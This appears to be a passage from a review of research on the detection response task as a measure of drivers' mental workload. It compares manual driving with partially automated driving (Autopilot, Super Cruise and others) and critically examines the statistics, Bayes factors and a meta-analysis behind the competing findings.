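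Tillman, Strayer and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling cognitive load effects of conversation between a passenger and driver*, used the DRT with a head-mounted light. Forty students took part in pairs, one as driver and one as passenger. Each driver spent about 14 minutes in each of three conditions on a simulated motorway with moderate traffic: driving alone, talking with the passenger in the next seat, and talking with the same person by hands-free phone. Each condition included about 200 stimuli. The mean response time was 466 milliseconds when driving alone, 502 with the passenger and 505 on the phone.

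Tillman and colleagues compared 22 versions of the model. The best one kept the rate at 5.05 in all three conditions, while the threshold rose from 1.24 for driving alone to 1.51 with the passenger and 1.48 on the phone. Time outside the decision stayed close to 210 milliseconds. With the unrounded estimates, the formula above gives mean response times of 456, 502 and 503 milliseconds, close to the observed ones. Versions in which only the rate explained the slowing fitted worse.

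They concluded that people become more cautious in more demanding situations, and that the DRT may detect this caution rather than a loss of capacity. They described the finding as surprising and called for more evidence. The higher threshold does not fully explain the effect of conversation. Drivers missed no stimuli when driving alone, but missed 4.7 per cent with the passenger and 3.5 per cent on the phone. The analysis left these misses out, and the model predicted hardly any.

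Tillman and colleagues suggested a DRT with two possible responses as a stronger test. A higher threshold and a lower rate both slow people down, but a higher threshold makes them more accurate and a lower rate makes them less accurate. A DRT with a single response can't separate the two this way because there are no wrong choices to count.

*Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention* (Castro, Strayer and colleagues, 2019) compared the ordinary DRT with a choice version. Twenty students turned a steering wheel to keep a triangle lined up with a ball that moved from side to side on a screen. In half of the one-minute runs, they also counted backwards by threes. The ordinary DRT used a light, and in the choice version the students pressed one of two switches to show whether the light was bright or dim. Each student responded to about 240 stimuli in each condition.

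Counting raised the mean response time in the ordinary DRT from 479 to 622 milliseconds. With the bright light, the model's threshold rose from 0.83 to 1.13 and its rate fell from 3.32 to 2.80, and both changes slowed the response. Time outside the decision fell from 175 to 152 milliseconds, which partly offset the slowing. Castro and colleagues estimated that the threshold and rate changes alone would have added 195 milliseconds, about 120 from the threshold and 75 from the rate.

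The choice version produced similar results. Counting slowed responses from 868 to 966 milliseconds and reduced accuracy from 77 to 75 per cent. Greater caution alone would have raised accuracy, so the drop suggests that counting also weakened the evidence people were collecting. The change in threshold still accounted for about 85 per cent of the slowing.

Both experiments with the DRT found greater caution under load, but only Castro and colleagues found a lower rate. Counting by threes slowed people about four times as much as conversation did, so a small fall in the rate may have been harder to detect in the conversation study. The experiments also used different main tasks and lights. Castro and colleagues conclude that slower responses alone do not show which process has changed.

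These results only partly support the cognitive control hypothesis. In the braking model of Engström and colleagues, cognitive control adds to the build-up of evidence, so evidence builds up more slowly when another task takes that control away. The lower rate that Castro and colleagues found fits this model, but the higher threshold needs a further explanation, such as a decision to put the main task first.

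During partial automation, differences in caution could slow or speed responses without any change in drivers' capacity. Drivers who take supervising seriously may wait longer before pressing, while those who trust the car may press more readily. Estimating the rate and threshold separately would help distinguish caution from capacity. It might also help separate overload from underload, although sleep loss, too, mainly lowers the rate.

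The rate may also be more closely related to driving than the threshold is. Castro and colleagues found that people with lower rates tended to steer less accurately, while the threshold was only weakly related to steering. The link was clearest in the choice version during counting, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation for the standard bright light was −0.38, and its range of plausible values included zero. Steering data came from only 17 people, so the link still needs to be confirmed by further research.

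Misses appear to have a separate cause. Castro and colleagues found that responses tailed off well before the next stimulus could arrive, whereas many would have come close to the time limit if misses were very slow responses that ran out of time. They concluded that people sometimes failed to register the light, and estimated that counting raised the chance of this from 5.0 to 6.1 per cent.

### How much known tasks slow the response

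Researchers can use the DRT without knowing which process workload changes, as long as tasks known to be harder reliably produce slower responses. The n-back task is useful for checking this because researchers can increase the memory load in steps while the listening and speaking stay the same. The levels include 0-back, 1-back and 2-back. In the 2-back version, the driver repeats the digit heard two before the latest.

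The table compares increases in mean response time from several experiments.

| Comparison | Setting | Increase (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger, against driving alone | Simulator (Tillman and colleagues) | 36 |
| Hands-free phone call, against driving alone | Simulator (Tillman and colleagues) | 39 |
| 1-back, against 0-back | Laboratory (Young and colleagues) | 90 |
| 1-back, against 0-back | Road (Young and colleagues) | 135 |
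| Counting back by threes, against steering alone | Steering task on a screen (Castro and colleagues) | 143 |
| Counting backwards, against driving alone | Motorway (Olsson and Burns) | 169 |

The order is plausible because a casual conversation has pauses and allows the driver to fall silent when traffic requires it, while counting and memory tasks keep going. However, the increases do not form a scale of workload, so an increase of 143 milliseconds does not mean four times the workload of an increase of 36. The experiments used different signals, including vibrations and lights in different positions, and the comparisons with the 0-back leave out the effect of listening and speaking.

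In *Response time and eye tracking datasets for activities demanding varying cognitive load*, Pillai, Ayare and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research in which response times rose with the demands of driving as well as the difficulty of a spoken task. They also published recordings from 28 people who sat at a desk and did the vibration DRT alone and with each of the three n-back levels, for about five minutes at a time. Other researchers can use these recordings to test new measures against the DRT.

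Boehm and colleagues describe a direct comparison of three workload measures in simulated and real driving, with secondary tasks of varying difficulty. The comparison used partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when differences between tasks are large relative to unexplained variation. It was 0.95 for the NASA-TLX questionnaire, 0.76 for the DRT and 0.33 for a brain response to the DRT stimulus. The questionnaire did best, but unlike the DRT, it cannot follow changes during a task.

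All these checks add a task to driving or steering, or make an added task harder. They are good evidence that the DRT detects extra load, but are less informative about partial automation, which takes tasks away, because none of them tested whether responses get steadily faster as demand falls below that of ordinary driving.

### Following workload from moment to moment

Averages over several minutes can hide short peaks in workload. Boehm and colleagues therefore tested whether a single response reflects what a person was doing in the few seconds before it. Their participants managed the drones with a mouse and responded to a buzz on the shoulder with a foot pedal. Each session had 21 two-minute runs. The computer recorded each time a participant checked a drone's fuel, refuelled it, tried to refuel it too early, or let it crash.

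Boehm and colleagues used these records to predict the response to each buzz. They built the predictions from one set of participants and tested them on others, which is demanding because people differ in both speed and strategy. Knowing just that an event had occurred in the previous 3, 4 or 5 seconds improved the predictions only a little.

Measures of how well participants were keeping track of the drones worked better. The most useful were the numbers of well-timed fuel checks and premature refuelling attempts in the previous 3 seconds, and the fuel left across the fleet, weighted towards the drones with the least. Responses were slower when fuel was low and when these checks and attempts were frequent. A change of one standard deviation in any of these measures changed response time by about as much as adding two drones to the fleet. Workload therefore seems to vary within seconds by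 amounts comparable to the effect of a lasting change in difficulty.

The method did not help predict whether a participant would miss a buzz. The best predictions used only the number of drones and the time spent on the task, and adding recent events made them worse. Boehm and colleagues suggest that some misses occur when people neglect the DRT for a while, which would again distinguish misses from slow responses.

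A single response is not a reliable measure of workload, even when a prediction works over thousands of responses. In the worked example above, response times had a standard deviation of 125 milliseconds even without the phone call, and the call lengthened them by only 50 milliseconds on average. A response of 500 milliseconds could easily come from either condition. Averaging 25 responses would reduce the random variation to about 25 milliseconds, but that takes around 100 seconds, and a short peak in workload may have passed by then. Researchers can instead average over many similar moments, such as every time fuel was low.

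Participants may also have responded more slowly because they chose to prioritize the drones over the buzzer when several drones were about to crash. Boehm and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift in priority could account for part of the link between events and response times. This shift would resemble the higher threshold in the accumulation models.

The study was meant to help automation adapt to its operator. Designers would use the DRT during development to learn which events go with high workload. The finished system would then estimate workload from those events alone, so operators would not have to keep responding to a buzzer. This would be harder in a partly automated car. The drone operators acted every few seconds, which left a record of what they were keeping track of, but a driver who is supervising well may only watch the road.

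## Do drivers respond more slowly when the car steers and controls its speed?

On average, drivers respond slightly more slowly when the car steers and controls its speed. In the main on-road studies, the same people drove with partial automation on and off. Their average response was up to about 40 milliseconds slower with it on, compared with a typical response time of 400 to 500 milliseconds. A difference this small is hard to tell from chance, and researchers have drawn different conclusions from very similar numbers.

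*80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018) compared manual driving with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, in a Tesla Model S. According to McWilliams and Ward, 22 people drove on a motorway for 60 minutes and responded to vibrations. They responded more slowly with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Their heart rates were lower with Autopilot on.

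Biondi and colleagues interpreted these results as a fall in arousal, or alertness. They cited the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. On this view, the drivers responded slowly because they had too little to do.

The slowing in the second half also means that the average for a whole drive may depend on the drive's length. If responses keep slowing under automation but stay steady in manual driving, a long test will show a larger effect than a short one, even with the same drivers and car.

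### Busy and quiet motorways

Stapel and colleagues used much shorter tests and still found slower responses during automated driving. Eight of their sixteen drivers owned a Tesla, and seven of those used Autopilot every day. The other eight drivers had never driven with automation. The tests took place on a busy road and a quiet one. The busy road was the eastern side of the Amsterdam ring road, which has 10 to 13 entrances and exits depending on the direction. The quiet road was a straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad with two lanes each way, where drivers stayed in the right-hand lane and usually followed a lorry at about 85 kilometres per hour.

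On each road, participants drove for about ten minutes manually and ten with Autopilot, in random order. They did the DRT, with 72 tones, during the second five minutes of each drive. Traffic was similar in the manual and automated drives, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

The table shows the mean response times of the six owners and eight newcomers with usable DRT data. It also shows their ratings on a version of the NASA-TLX questionnaire, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings include those of a seventh owner.

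| Road and drivers | Response time, manual (ms) | Response time, automated (ms) | Difference (ms) | Rated workload, manual | Rated workload, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, owners | 491 | 548 | +57 | 48 | 24 |
| Busy, newcomers | 460 | 532 | +72 | 43 | 43 |
| Quiet, owners | 386 | 379 | −7 | 32 | 10 |
| Quiet, newcomers | 420 | 451 | +31 | 30 | 25 |

Overall, drivers responded 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot on. If automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about six times in a thousand (p = .006). Working back from the test statistic gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 63 milliseconds, so the study is good evidence of some slowing but an imprecise measure of its size.

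Automation added 64 milliseconds to drivers' response times on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one. Stapel and colleagues compare the busy-road figure with one from the ISO standard, in which driving adds an average of 52 milliseconds to the response time of someone who is not driving. Autopilot in heavy traffic therefore added about as much delay as driving usually does. However, the difference between the two roads was not statistically significant (p = .065). Automation may slow drivers more in busy traffic, but the study had too few drivers to establish this.

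The type of road had a larger effect than the automation. Averaged over manual and automated driving, responses were 99 milliseconds slower on the busy road. Drivers, who were supposed to supervise the car, evidently kept reacting to the traffic while it steered.

Automation slowed owners' responses by an average of 25 milliseconds and newcomers' by about 52. With only six owners and eight newcomers, this difference could easily be due to chance. Drivers missed slightly more tones with the automation on, but that difference was not significant either.

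Stapel and colleagues concluded that attentively supervising the automation takes slightly more mental work than driving manually. They considered this a healthy workload and did not think the drivers were underloaded. The experimenters repeatedly reminded the drivers to watch the road, and an instructor sat beside them. The researchers therefore present their results as a measure of workload when people use the system as intended, which may differ from everyday use.

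### Lane changes and conversation

Stapel and colleagues also filmed the road and the driver to check what was happening at each tone. During lane changes on the busy road, owners responded 240 milliseconds more slowly than at other times, and newcomers 261 milliseconds. Owners missed 12 per cent of the tones during lane changes, and newcomers 19 per cent. The slowing was similar to the effect of the 1-back memory task, which adds 232 milliseconds to response times during manual driving, according to the ISO standard.

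Drivers also responded 240 milliseconds more slowly when they were speaking. Three of the 14 drivers accounted for 65 per cent of the conversation, so this figure depends heavily on a few people. Drivers' responses were not reliably slower when somebody else in the car was speaking.

The slowing during speech is much larger than the 36 milliseconds Tillman and colleagues found for a conversation with a passenger, but their average also included the time drivers spent listening or silent. They also used a light as the signal, and a tone may be harder for drivers to hear over their own voices.

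Lane changes cannot explain the 38-millisecond effect of automation, because Stapel and colleagues excluded them from that comparison. They also excluded slow traffic and any period when a driver used or switched off the automation against instructions. These exclusions removed about 10 per cent of the tones overall and 17 to 19 per cent on the busy road. The researchers kept the tones that came during conversation because they considered talking a normal part of driving. When they removed those tones as a check, the effect became slightly smaller but remained significant.

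Brief events like these can distort a comparison of whole drives. Suppose 5 per cent of the stimuli in a manual drive coincide with lane changes, compared with 10 per cent in an automated drive. If each lane change adds 250 milliseconds to the response time, the automated average will be about 12 milliseconds slower even if supervising takes no more effort than driving. The biggest road study, described below, found a difference of about this size. If drivers change lanes less often with the automation on, the comparison will err in the other direction.

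### Drivers' own ratings

Owners rated their workload 23 points lower with Autopilot on. On the busy road, their rating fell from 48 to 24, even though their responses slowed by 57 milliseconds. Newcomers gave almost the same ratings with and without automation.

Stapel and colleagues think that experienced users underestimate how much work monitoring takes. If so, these drivers may also overestimate how much attention they can spare for a phone or touchscreen.

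The contrast may also arise because the questionnaire asks about physical effort, time pressure and frustration, which automation could reduce even if supervising takes more thought. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since ratings of mental demand showed a similar pattern to the overall ratings. Stapel and colleagues also recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, and they acknowledge that the owners' ratings may reflect general satisfaction with the car, though satisfaction would not obviously slow their responses to a tone.

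The newcomers' ratings were also surprising in light of earlier questionnaire studies. Stapel and colleagues cite a review of these studies in which people, most of them also new to automation, rated their workload 13.5 percentage points lower with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. Most of the studies used simulators, and Stapel and colleagues suspect that new users relax more easily there than on a real motorway because a simulator does not convey the risk of letting a car steer itself at speed.

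### Three cars on a straight desert road

The Utah group repeated the comparison with more cars and did not find the same slowing. In *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2020) reported a pilot study that found no difference between manual and automated driving on any of five measures, including the DRT, heart rate and brain activity.

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) describe what appears to be the same pilot in an appendix to *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*. They report 38 drivers, while a later paper from the group reports 28. Participants drove a very straight, quiet 44-mile stretch of Interstate 80 west of Salt Lake City. They drove in one direction with the automation on and in the other with it off, and responded to vibrations.

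Twenty-four people drove each car. In the Cadillac, the mean response time was 21 milliseconds shorter with the automation on, and in the Volvo it was 22 milliseconds longer. In the Tesla Model S, the model Biondi and colleagues had used, the mean was 441 milliseconds with the automation on and 445 with it off. The average difference across the three cars was about 1 millisecond.

The pilot therefore does not support the earlier Utah finding. It conflicts less clearly with the Dutch results, because its road was more like the quiet motorway in Stapel and colleagues' study, where automation made little difference. The pilot could also have missed an average effect of 10 or 15 milliseconds, because two of the cars showed differences of about 20 milliseconds in opposite directions.

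### Seventy-one new users in four cars

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, designed their main study to test fairly whether automation makes no difference to drivers. It included 71 new users, 39 aged 21 to 42 and 32 aged 43 to 64. The study used a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90 on two motorways, one carrying about 175,000 vehicles a day and the other about 19,000.

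The table shows the mean response times, averaged over the two motorways.

| Age group and car | Manual (ms) | Automated (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, Cadillac | 437 | 459 | +22 |
| Younger, Nissan | 443 | 463 | +20 |
| Younger, Tesla | 455 | 468 | +13 |
| Younger, Volvo | 480 | 489 | +9 |
| Older, Cadillac | 498 | 506 | +8 |
| Older, Nissan | 495 | 529 | +34 |
| Older, Tesla | 498 | 508 | +10 |
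| Older, Volvo | 523 | 518 | −5 |

Responses were slower with automation in seven of the eight groups, and the average difference was about 14 milliseconds. If the eight results were independent and automation had no effect, seven or more would differ in the same direction about 7 per cent of the time. But most participants drove more than one car, so the results are not independent, and a few people whom automation slowed a lot could have affected several rows of the table.

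The researchers' own test, which allowed for the repeated drives, gave a p-value of .10, above the usual cut-off of .05. They found no difference in heart rate either. They concluded that new users can keep their alertness and mental effort at about the same level as in manual driving.

The test statistic implies a rough 95 per cent interval from 3 milliseconds faster to 30 milliseconds slower, so the p-value of .10 does not show that the difference is zero. With that interval, an average slowing as large as the 64 milliseconds on the Amsterdam ring road is very unlikely for these drivers and roads, but a slowing of 20 milliseconds would fit the data well. The interval from Stapel and colleagues started at 13 milliseconds, so an average slowing of 15 to 30 milliseconds would be compatible with both studies, although one used a tone and the other a vibration.

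Drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel in all four cars, including the Cadillac, whose Super Cruise system is meant for hands-off driving. Autopilot in Stapel and colleagues' Tesla also required hands on the wheel. The results from both studies therefore apply to hands-on supervision, and drivers with their hands off the wheel may supervise differently.

### A second analysis of the same drivers

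In a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, Strayer and colleagues analysed data from what are evidently the same 71 drivers. The mean response time was 474 milliseconds in manual driving and 486 with automation. This gap is slightly smaller than the one in Lohani and colleagues' paper, but it was statistically significant (p = .038). The one-point drop in hit rate, which Lohani and colleagues did not test, was also significant (p < .001).

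Lohani and colleagues averaged each driver's results over both motorways, after finding no significant difference between them. Strayer and colleagues analysed the roads separately, which gives more data points and can make a small effect easier to detect. They found that responses were 17 milliseconds slower on the quieter, more winding road. The effect of automation was about the same on both roads, so this study does not support the idea that automation slows drivers more in heavy traffic. However, it is a weak test of that idea because the roads differed in curves as well as traffic.

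The two analyses give similar estimates of the effect and differ mainly in which side of the .05 cut-off the result falls. Both p-values may also be slightly too low, because the analyses accounted for some drivers being faster than others in general but treated automation as changing everyone's response time by the same amount. If it slows some drivers and speeds up others, the average effect is less certain than these p-values indicate.

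Strayer and colleagues took the slower responses as a sign that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road when the automation was on. One participant who had driven all four cars told them that the automation worked well but needed watching. They also stressed that the effect was tiny, since automation accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in response times and differences between people accounted for far more.

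The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), a summary for general readers, calls the results promising but adds that these drivers were new to the systems, had been well trained and had a researcher beside them. Many owners never receive such training. The participants also could not use their phones or play music, so the study compares careful supervision of the automation with careful manual driving.

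### What the Bayes factor compares

Lohani and colleagues also argued for no difference using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. For the DRT it was 0.0002, so the data were about 5,000 times as probable under a model without automation as under a model with it. On the scale they used, anything below 0.01 is "extreme evidence" for no effect.

This sounds much stronger than a p-value of .10, but the two numbers answer different questions. The p-value concerns the average effect of automation. For the Bayes factor, Lohani and colleagues compared these two models:

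- The restricted model included the driver's age group, the car, and the combination of the two.
- The full model included all of this plus automation, and also allowed the effect of automation to differ by age group, by car, and by every combination of age group and car.

The full model therefore had eight extra quantities to estimate: one for the average effect of automation, one for how that effect differed between age groups, three for how it differed between the four cars, and three for the combinations of age group and car. A Bayes factor penalises this flexibility. Because the full model allowed for many patterns that did not occur, such as drivers responding much more slowly in the Nissan and much faster in the Volvo, it gave less probability to the pattern that did.

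The Bayes factor is good evidence against those effects taken together, particularly against large effects of automation that vary a lot between cars or age groups. It does not show that the average effect is zero. If automation slowed responses by a small and fairly uniform amount, the seven extra quantities would improve the model's fit only a little, and the model would still be penalized for including them.

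The study's other measures suggest that the penalty contributed substantially to the result. The average effect of automation was much closer to zero for heart rate (test statistic 0.05) than for the DRT (2.76). If the Bayes factors mainly reflected the average effect, the one for heart rate should have favoured no effect more strongly, but both were 0.0002.

A comparison that added only the average effect of automation would have been more informative. A common approximation gives an idea of the result:

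Bayes factor ≈ e^(F/2) ÷ √n

Here F is the test statistic for automation, 2.76, and n is the number of observations. The 71 drivers completed 192 sessions, each with a manual and an automated average, so n is about 384. This gives 3.97 ÷ 19.6, or about 0.2. Counting each driver only once, so that n is 71, gives about 0.5. On this rough calculation, the data are between two and five times as probable with no average effect as with one. That would be anecdotal or moderate evidence on Lohani and colleagues' scale.

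The approximation assumes that a wide range of effects, including some very large ones, seemed plausible before seeing the data. Someone who had expected an effect of 10 to 20 milliseconds would find less support for no difference, or even some support for a slowing. A more direct approach would be to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, this study would comfortably show that the two kinds of driving are equivalent, but with a limit of 10 milliseconds it would not.

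### Pooling the studies

An effect this small is easier to judge from several studies together. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. Its workload part used 47 results from 26 groups of participants, half of them on the road and half in simulators.

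The studies measured workload in different ways, so Vasta and Biondi converted each result to a standardised mean change, which is the difference between automated and manual driving divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means workload seemed higher with automation, and a positive value means it seemed higher in manual driving.

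| Type of measure | Standardised mean change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Behavioural, mostly DRT response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| Physiological, such as heart rate | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Drivers' own ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |

Vasta and Biondi concluded that workload is about the same with and without automation. The average difference is close to zero partly because it combines measures that point in opposite directions. Drivers tended to rate their workload lower with automation, although the difference was not significant, but they performed slightly worse on the behavioural measures. Stapel and colleagues had found the same contrast among Tesla owners.

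Nine of the ten behavioural results were DRT response times, so the second row of the table is the most relevant to whether drivers respond more slowly. It suggests that they do, slightly. Vasta and Biondi were cautious about this finding, partly because only two of the eight studies it was based on found a significant effect. One was Stapel and colleagues' study, and the other followed drivers over several weeks of practice.

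Counting significant results is a poor way to judge a small effect, though, because a study of 30 drivers will usually miss one. Comparing effect sizes is better, and those in the behavioural results varied no more than chance would produce. The studies that reported "no difference" therefore did not measurably conflict with those that reported slower responses. The "no difference" studies included Biondi and Jajo's road study of 30 mostly young drivers and two simulator studies that compared separate groups of people, which makes small differences especially hard to detect.

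The change of −0.132 is hard to convert to milliseconds. Using the standard deviation of response times in Strayer and colleagues' study, about 170 milliseconds, it would be about 22 milliseconds. But Vasta and Biondi calculated some changes from means and standard deviations and others from partial eta squared, a measure of statistical effect, and the two methods can give very different results. For the 38-millisecond slowing in Stapel and colleagues' study, the first method gives about 0.2 and the second about 0.9. The second is larger because it compares the slowing with how much the slowing varied between drivers, which was far less than the variation in their usual response times.

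### Missing studies and repeated drivers

Vasta and Biondi also looked for publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish significant results more readily than others. If journals publish small studies only when the results are striking, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Vasta and Biondi found this pattern among the workload results and took it as another reason to doubt that the two kinds of driving differ.

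The test covered all 47 results together, including questionnaires and heart rate, so it does not show whether the response times are exaggerated. Small studies can also show larger effects for other reasons, such as harder tasks or busier roads. Still, the interval for the behavioural results ends at −0.022, close enough to zero that even modest bias could explain why the interval excludes it.

The choice of studies matters for the same reason. Vasta and Biondi searched for peer-reviewed work published between January 2010 and May 2024, which excludes reports such as Strayer and colleagues'. Their list of road studies also leaves out two of the Utah papers, the 2020 pilot and, despite discussing it in their introduction, the 2018 Tesla study. Including both would probably have changed little overall, since the Tesla study found slower responses and the pilot found almost no difference.

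A more serious problem is that the list seems to include one group of drivers twice. Lohani and colleagues' study and a 2023 paper by Biondi and colleagues, which looked at how response times changed during the drive, are separate entries, but both have 71 participants, 25 of them women. If they are the same people, counting them as two independent groups makes the pooled result look more precise than it is. The interval already comes close to zero, so removing the duplicate could make the slowing statistically non-significant even if the estimate hardly changed.

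## How do response times change during a long drive and over weeks of use?

Over a single drive, drivers' responses tend to slow more with the automation on than in manual driving. Over weeks of use, the extra delay under automation may shrink, at least on easy roads. A study can miss the slowing within a drive if it averages response times over the whole drive, and it can't detect the change over weeks if it tests each driver only once.

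The table shows invented data for one manual drive and three automated drives. Each drive has eight equal periods, and response times change by the same amount from one period to the next.

| Invented drive | First period (ms) | Last period (ms) | Average (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 470 | 470 | 470 |
| Automated, constant delay | 484 | 484 | 484 |
| Automated, growing delay | 470 | 498 | 484 |
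| Automated, faster at first | 456 | 512 | 484 |

Responses in all three automated drives average 14 milliseconds slower than in the manual drive, about the difference that Lohani and colleagues found among their 71 drivers. In one, supervising slows the driver by the same amount throughout. In another, the delay grows from zero to 28 milliseconds. In the last, the driver starts faster than in manual driving and finishes 42 milliseconds slower.

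Response times averaged 468 milliseconds in the first half of the last drive. From that half alone, automation would have seemed to make no difference.

### Fatigue, boredom, learning and trust

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of fatigue. Passive fatigue is the low arousal that comes from having too little to do. Active fatigue builds up with mental effort and time on a task. Sleep-related fatigue depends on sleep and the body clock. Any of them could slow the button press.

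Boredom accompanies passive fatigue, because people with a dull task may start thinking about something else to stay alert. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated automated car. Over the session, their pupils shrank and their responses to occasional sounds tended to slow, and they reported more mind-wandering at the end. In a manual driving experiment, fatigue set in later when a game-like system rewarded people for driving well. Some of the decline over a drive may therefore come from falling motivation, which a reward can restore.

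People should respond faster in both manual and automated driving as they get used to the DRT. Learning to supervise the car should also make them respond faster, but mainly when the automation is on.

The effect of growing trust on response times is harder to predict. A driver who trusts the car may check it less often, which would leave more attention for the buzzer and speed up responses. But the driver may also start to daydream and respond more slowly.

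A trend in response times combines all these effects, so we can't infer its cause from its direction. If response times stay level for an hour, growing skill may be offsetting growing fatigue. Comparing the automated drive with a manual drive of the same length helps, because both should involve the same practice with the button and much of the same tiredness. The difference between the two trends is a better guide to the effect of supervising the automation than the automated trend alone.

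Researchers often call a slowdown under automation a vigilance decrement, by analogy with Mackworth's experiments. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) tested how well this analogy fits driving research. They listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments, such as rare signals, frequent distracting events and a long session, and looked for them in 69 tasks from 39 driving publications. Tasks in which people responded to ordinary driving events had 36 per cent of the features on average, compared with 64 per cent for tasks that researchers added to the driving.

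The DRT's signals are frequent and easy to notice, unlike those in the classic experiments. A driver receives about 15 a minute, while Mackworth's observers waited for a rare, slight movement of a clock hand. Slower presses late in a drive may mean that the driver has become less alert, but they are not direct evidence that the driver would miss a rare event on the road.

### The same drivers, with and without a trend

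Biondi and colleagues published the most relevant road study in 2023. They recorded response times over eight successive periods in four models of car, each driven manually and with partial automation. Responses slowed over time, and slowed more when the automation was on, which they interpreted as a greater vigilance decrement. Vasta and Biondi note in their meta-analysis that the study found no overall difference between manual and automated driving.

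The 71 drivers in the 2023 study are almost certainly the ones in Lohani and colleagues' study. The two studies have the same numbers of men and women, the same four models of car and two researchers in common. The ages also match. Vasta and Biondi give a mean age of 40.8 for the 2023 study, which is halfway between the means of the two age groups in Lohani and colleagues' paper, 28.8 and 52.7.

Vasta and Biondi list 160 minutes of driving for one study and 80 for the other, but both figures could describe the same tests. Each person made four 20-minute drives in each car they tested, which is 80 minutes per car. Someone who tested all four cars would have spent 160 minutes driving manually and another 160 with automation.

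The group also reused these data in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as a secondary analysis of the earlier study.

If the drivers are the same, "no difference" and "greater decline" come from different comparisons of the same data. Lohani and colleagues compared the averages for manual and automated driving. Biondi and colleagues also compared how response times changed over the test. As the invented drives show, averages can differ little even when trends differ greatly. The Bayes factor that Lohani and colleagues called "extreme evidence" for no effect also used averages, so it is not evidence against a steeper decline.

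A trend in response times within a drive can also be easier to detect than a difference in averages between manual and automated drives. The start and end of one drive share the same driver, car and day, so these factors don't distort the comparison. Separate manual and automated drives may differ in traffic, weather or how tired the driver was at the start.

The road itself can create a false trend, though. According to the 2024 paper, participants drove each motorway in one direction with automation and in the other without it. If the far end of the route was more demanding, responses would slow on the way out and speed up on the way back, whichever mode the driver was using. The researchers varied which mode came first, which should largely remove this effect from the group averages, but the effect could still distort the trend for any one driver.

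In preliminary analyses, Lohani and colleagues found that time explained no significant variation in their measures, so they left it out of their main model. They also said they had no theoretical or empirical reason to include it, but the slower responses in the second half of the group's 2018 Tesla drives, which McWilliams and Ward describe, were an empirical reason to do so.

It is also unclear whether Lohani and colleagues meant time as the minutes since the start of a drive or as the order of the drives. In either case, adding time as a single factor tests only whether responses change overall. If responses slowed by 20 milliseconds over an automated drive and sped up by 10 over a manual one, the overall trend would be a slowing of only 5 milliseconds. A study could easily miss that trend, even though the changes in the two modes differed by 30 milliseconds.

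This can't be the whole explanation, because Biondi and colleagues found an overall slowing as well as the difference between modes. Their analysis, which used eight periods, may have been more sensitive than the preliminary check. Both analyses probably used the same drivers, so the steeper decline still needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

Biondi and colleagues also found that response times differed between cars and were longest in the Volvo, which they attributed to the design of the cars' displays and controls. In Lohani and colleagues' averages, however, responses were already slowest in the Volvo during manual driving, by at least 25 milliseconds in both age groups, so its automation displays are unlikely to be the main reason, although other features of the car could be.

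### Hour-long drives in simulators

A 20-minute drive may end before fatigue or boredom has much effect. Two simulator studies in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis lasted an hour. Both compared a group who drove manually with a group who supervised partial automation, and neither found a difference in average response time over the whole hour.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 48 people aged 20 to 35. After 40 minutes, the automation group responded more slowly than the manual group and had higher EEG alpha power. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and alpha power is the strength of rhythms at 8 to 12 cycles per second, which usually rises when people are relaxed or disengaged. The groups' ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ.

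Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 58 people aged 20 to 30. The automation group responded faster than the manual group in the first 10 minutes, but not over the full hour. Vasta and Biondi therefore count the study among those in which responses slowed more under automation.

The paper is less consistent about when the automation group had smaller pupils. Its table shows them in the first 10 to 20 minutes, but its discussion places them in the later part of the drive. The timing matters because smaller pupils usually go with lower workload or arousal. If the table is right, the automation group had both faster responses and smaller pupils at the start, which would be expected if supervising was easy at first.

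The two simulator studies found the same direction of change but different timing. Zhang and colleagues found a difference only after 40 minutes, while the early advantage in Zhao and colleagues' study lasted only for the first 10 minutes. In classic vigilance experiments, most of the decline comes within 15 minutes. These results therefore don't support any particular time limit for supervising a car without a break.

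A difference found in only one part of a drive may also be due to chance. If researchers compare two groups in six separate 10-minute periods, they have about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even when automation has no effect, assuming the tests are independent. A single test of whether the two groups' trends differ over the whole hour avoids this problem.

The 2018 Tesla study, the 2023 road study and both simulator studies all suggest that responses slow more over an automated drive than over a manual one. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the studies. *Mind the road*, a simulator study in which people watched for hazards instead of responding to a buzzer, found a similar pattern. Detection times rose slightly during automated driving and stayed about level during manual driving.

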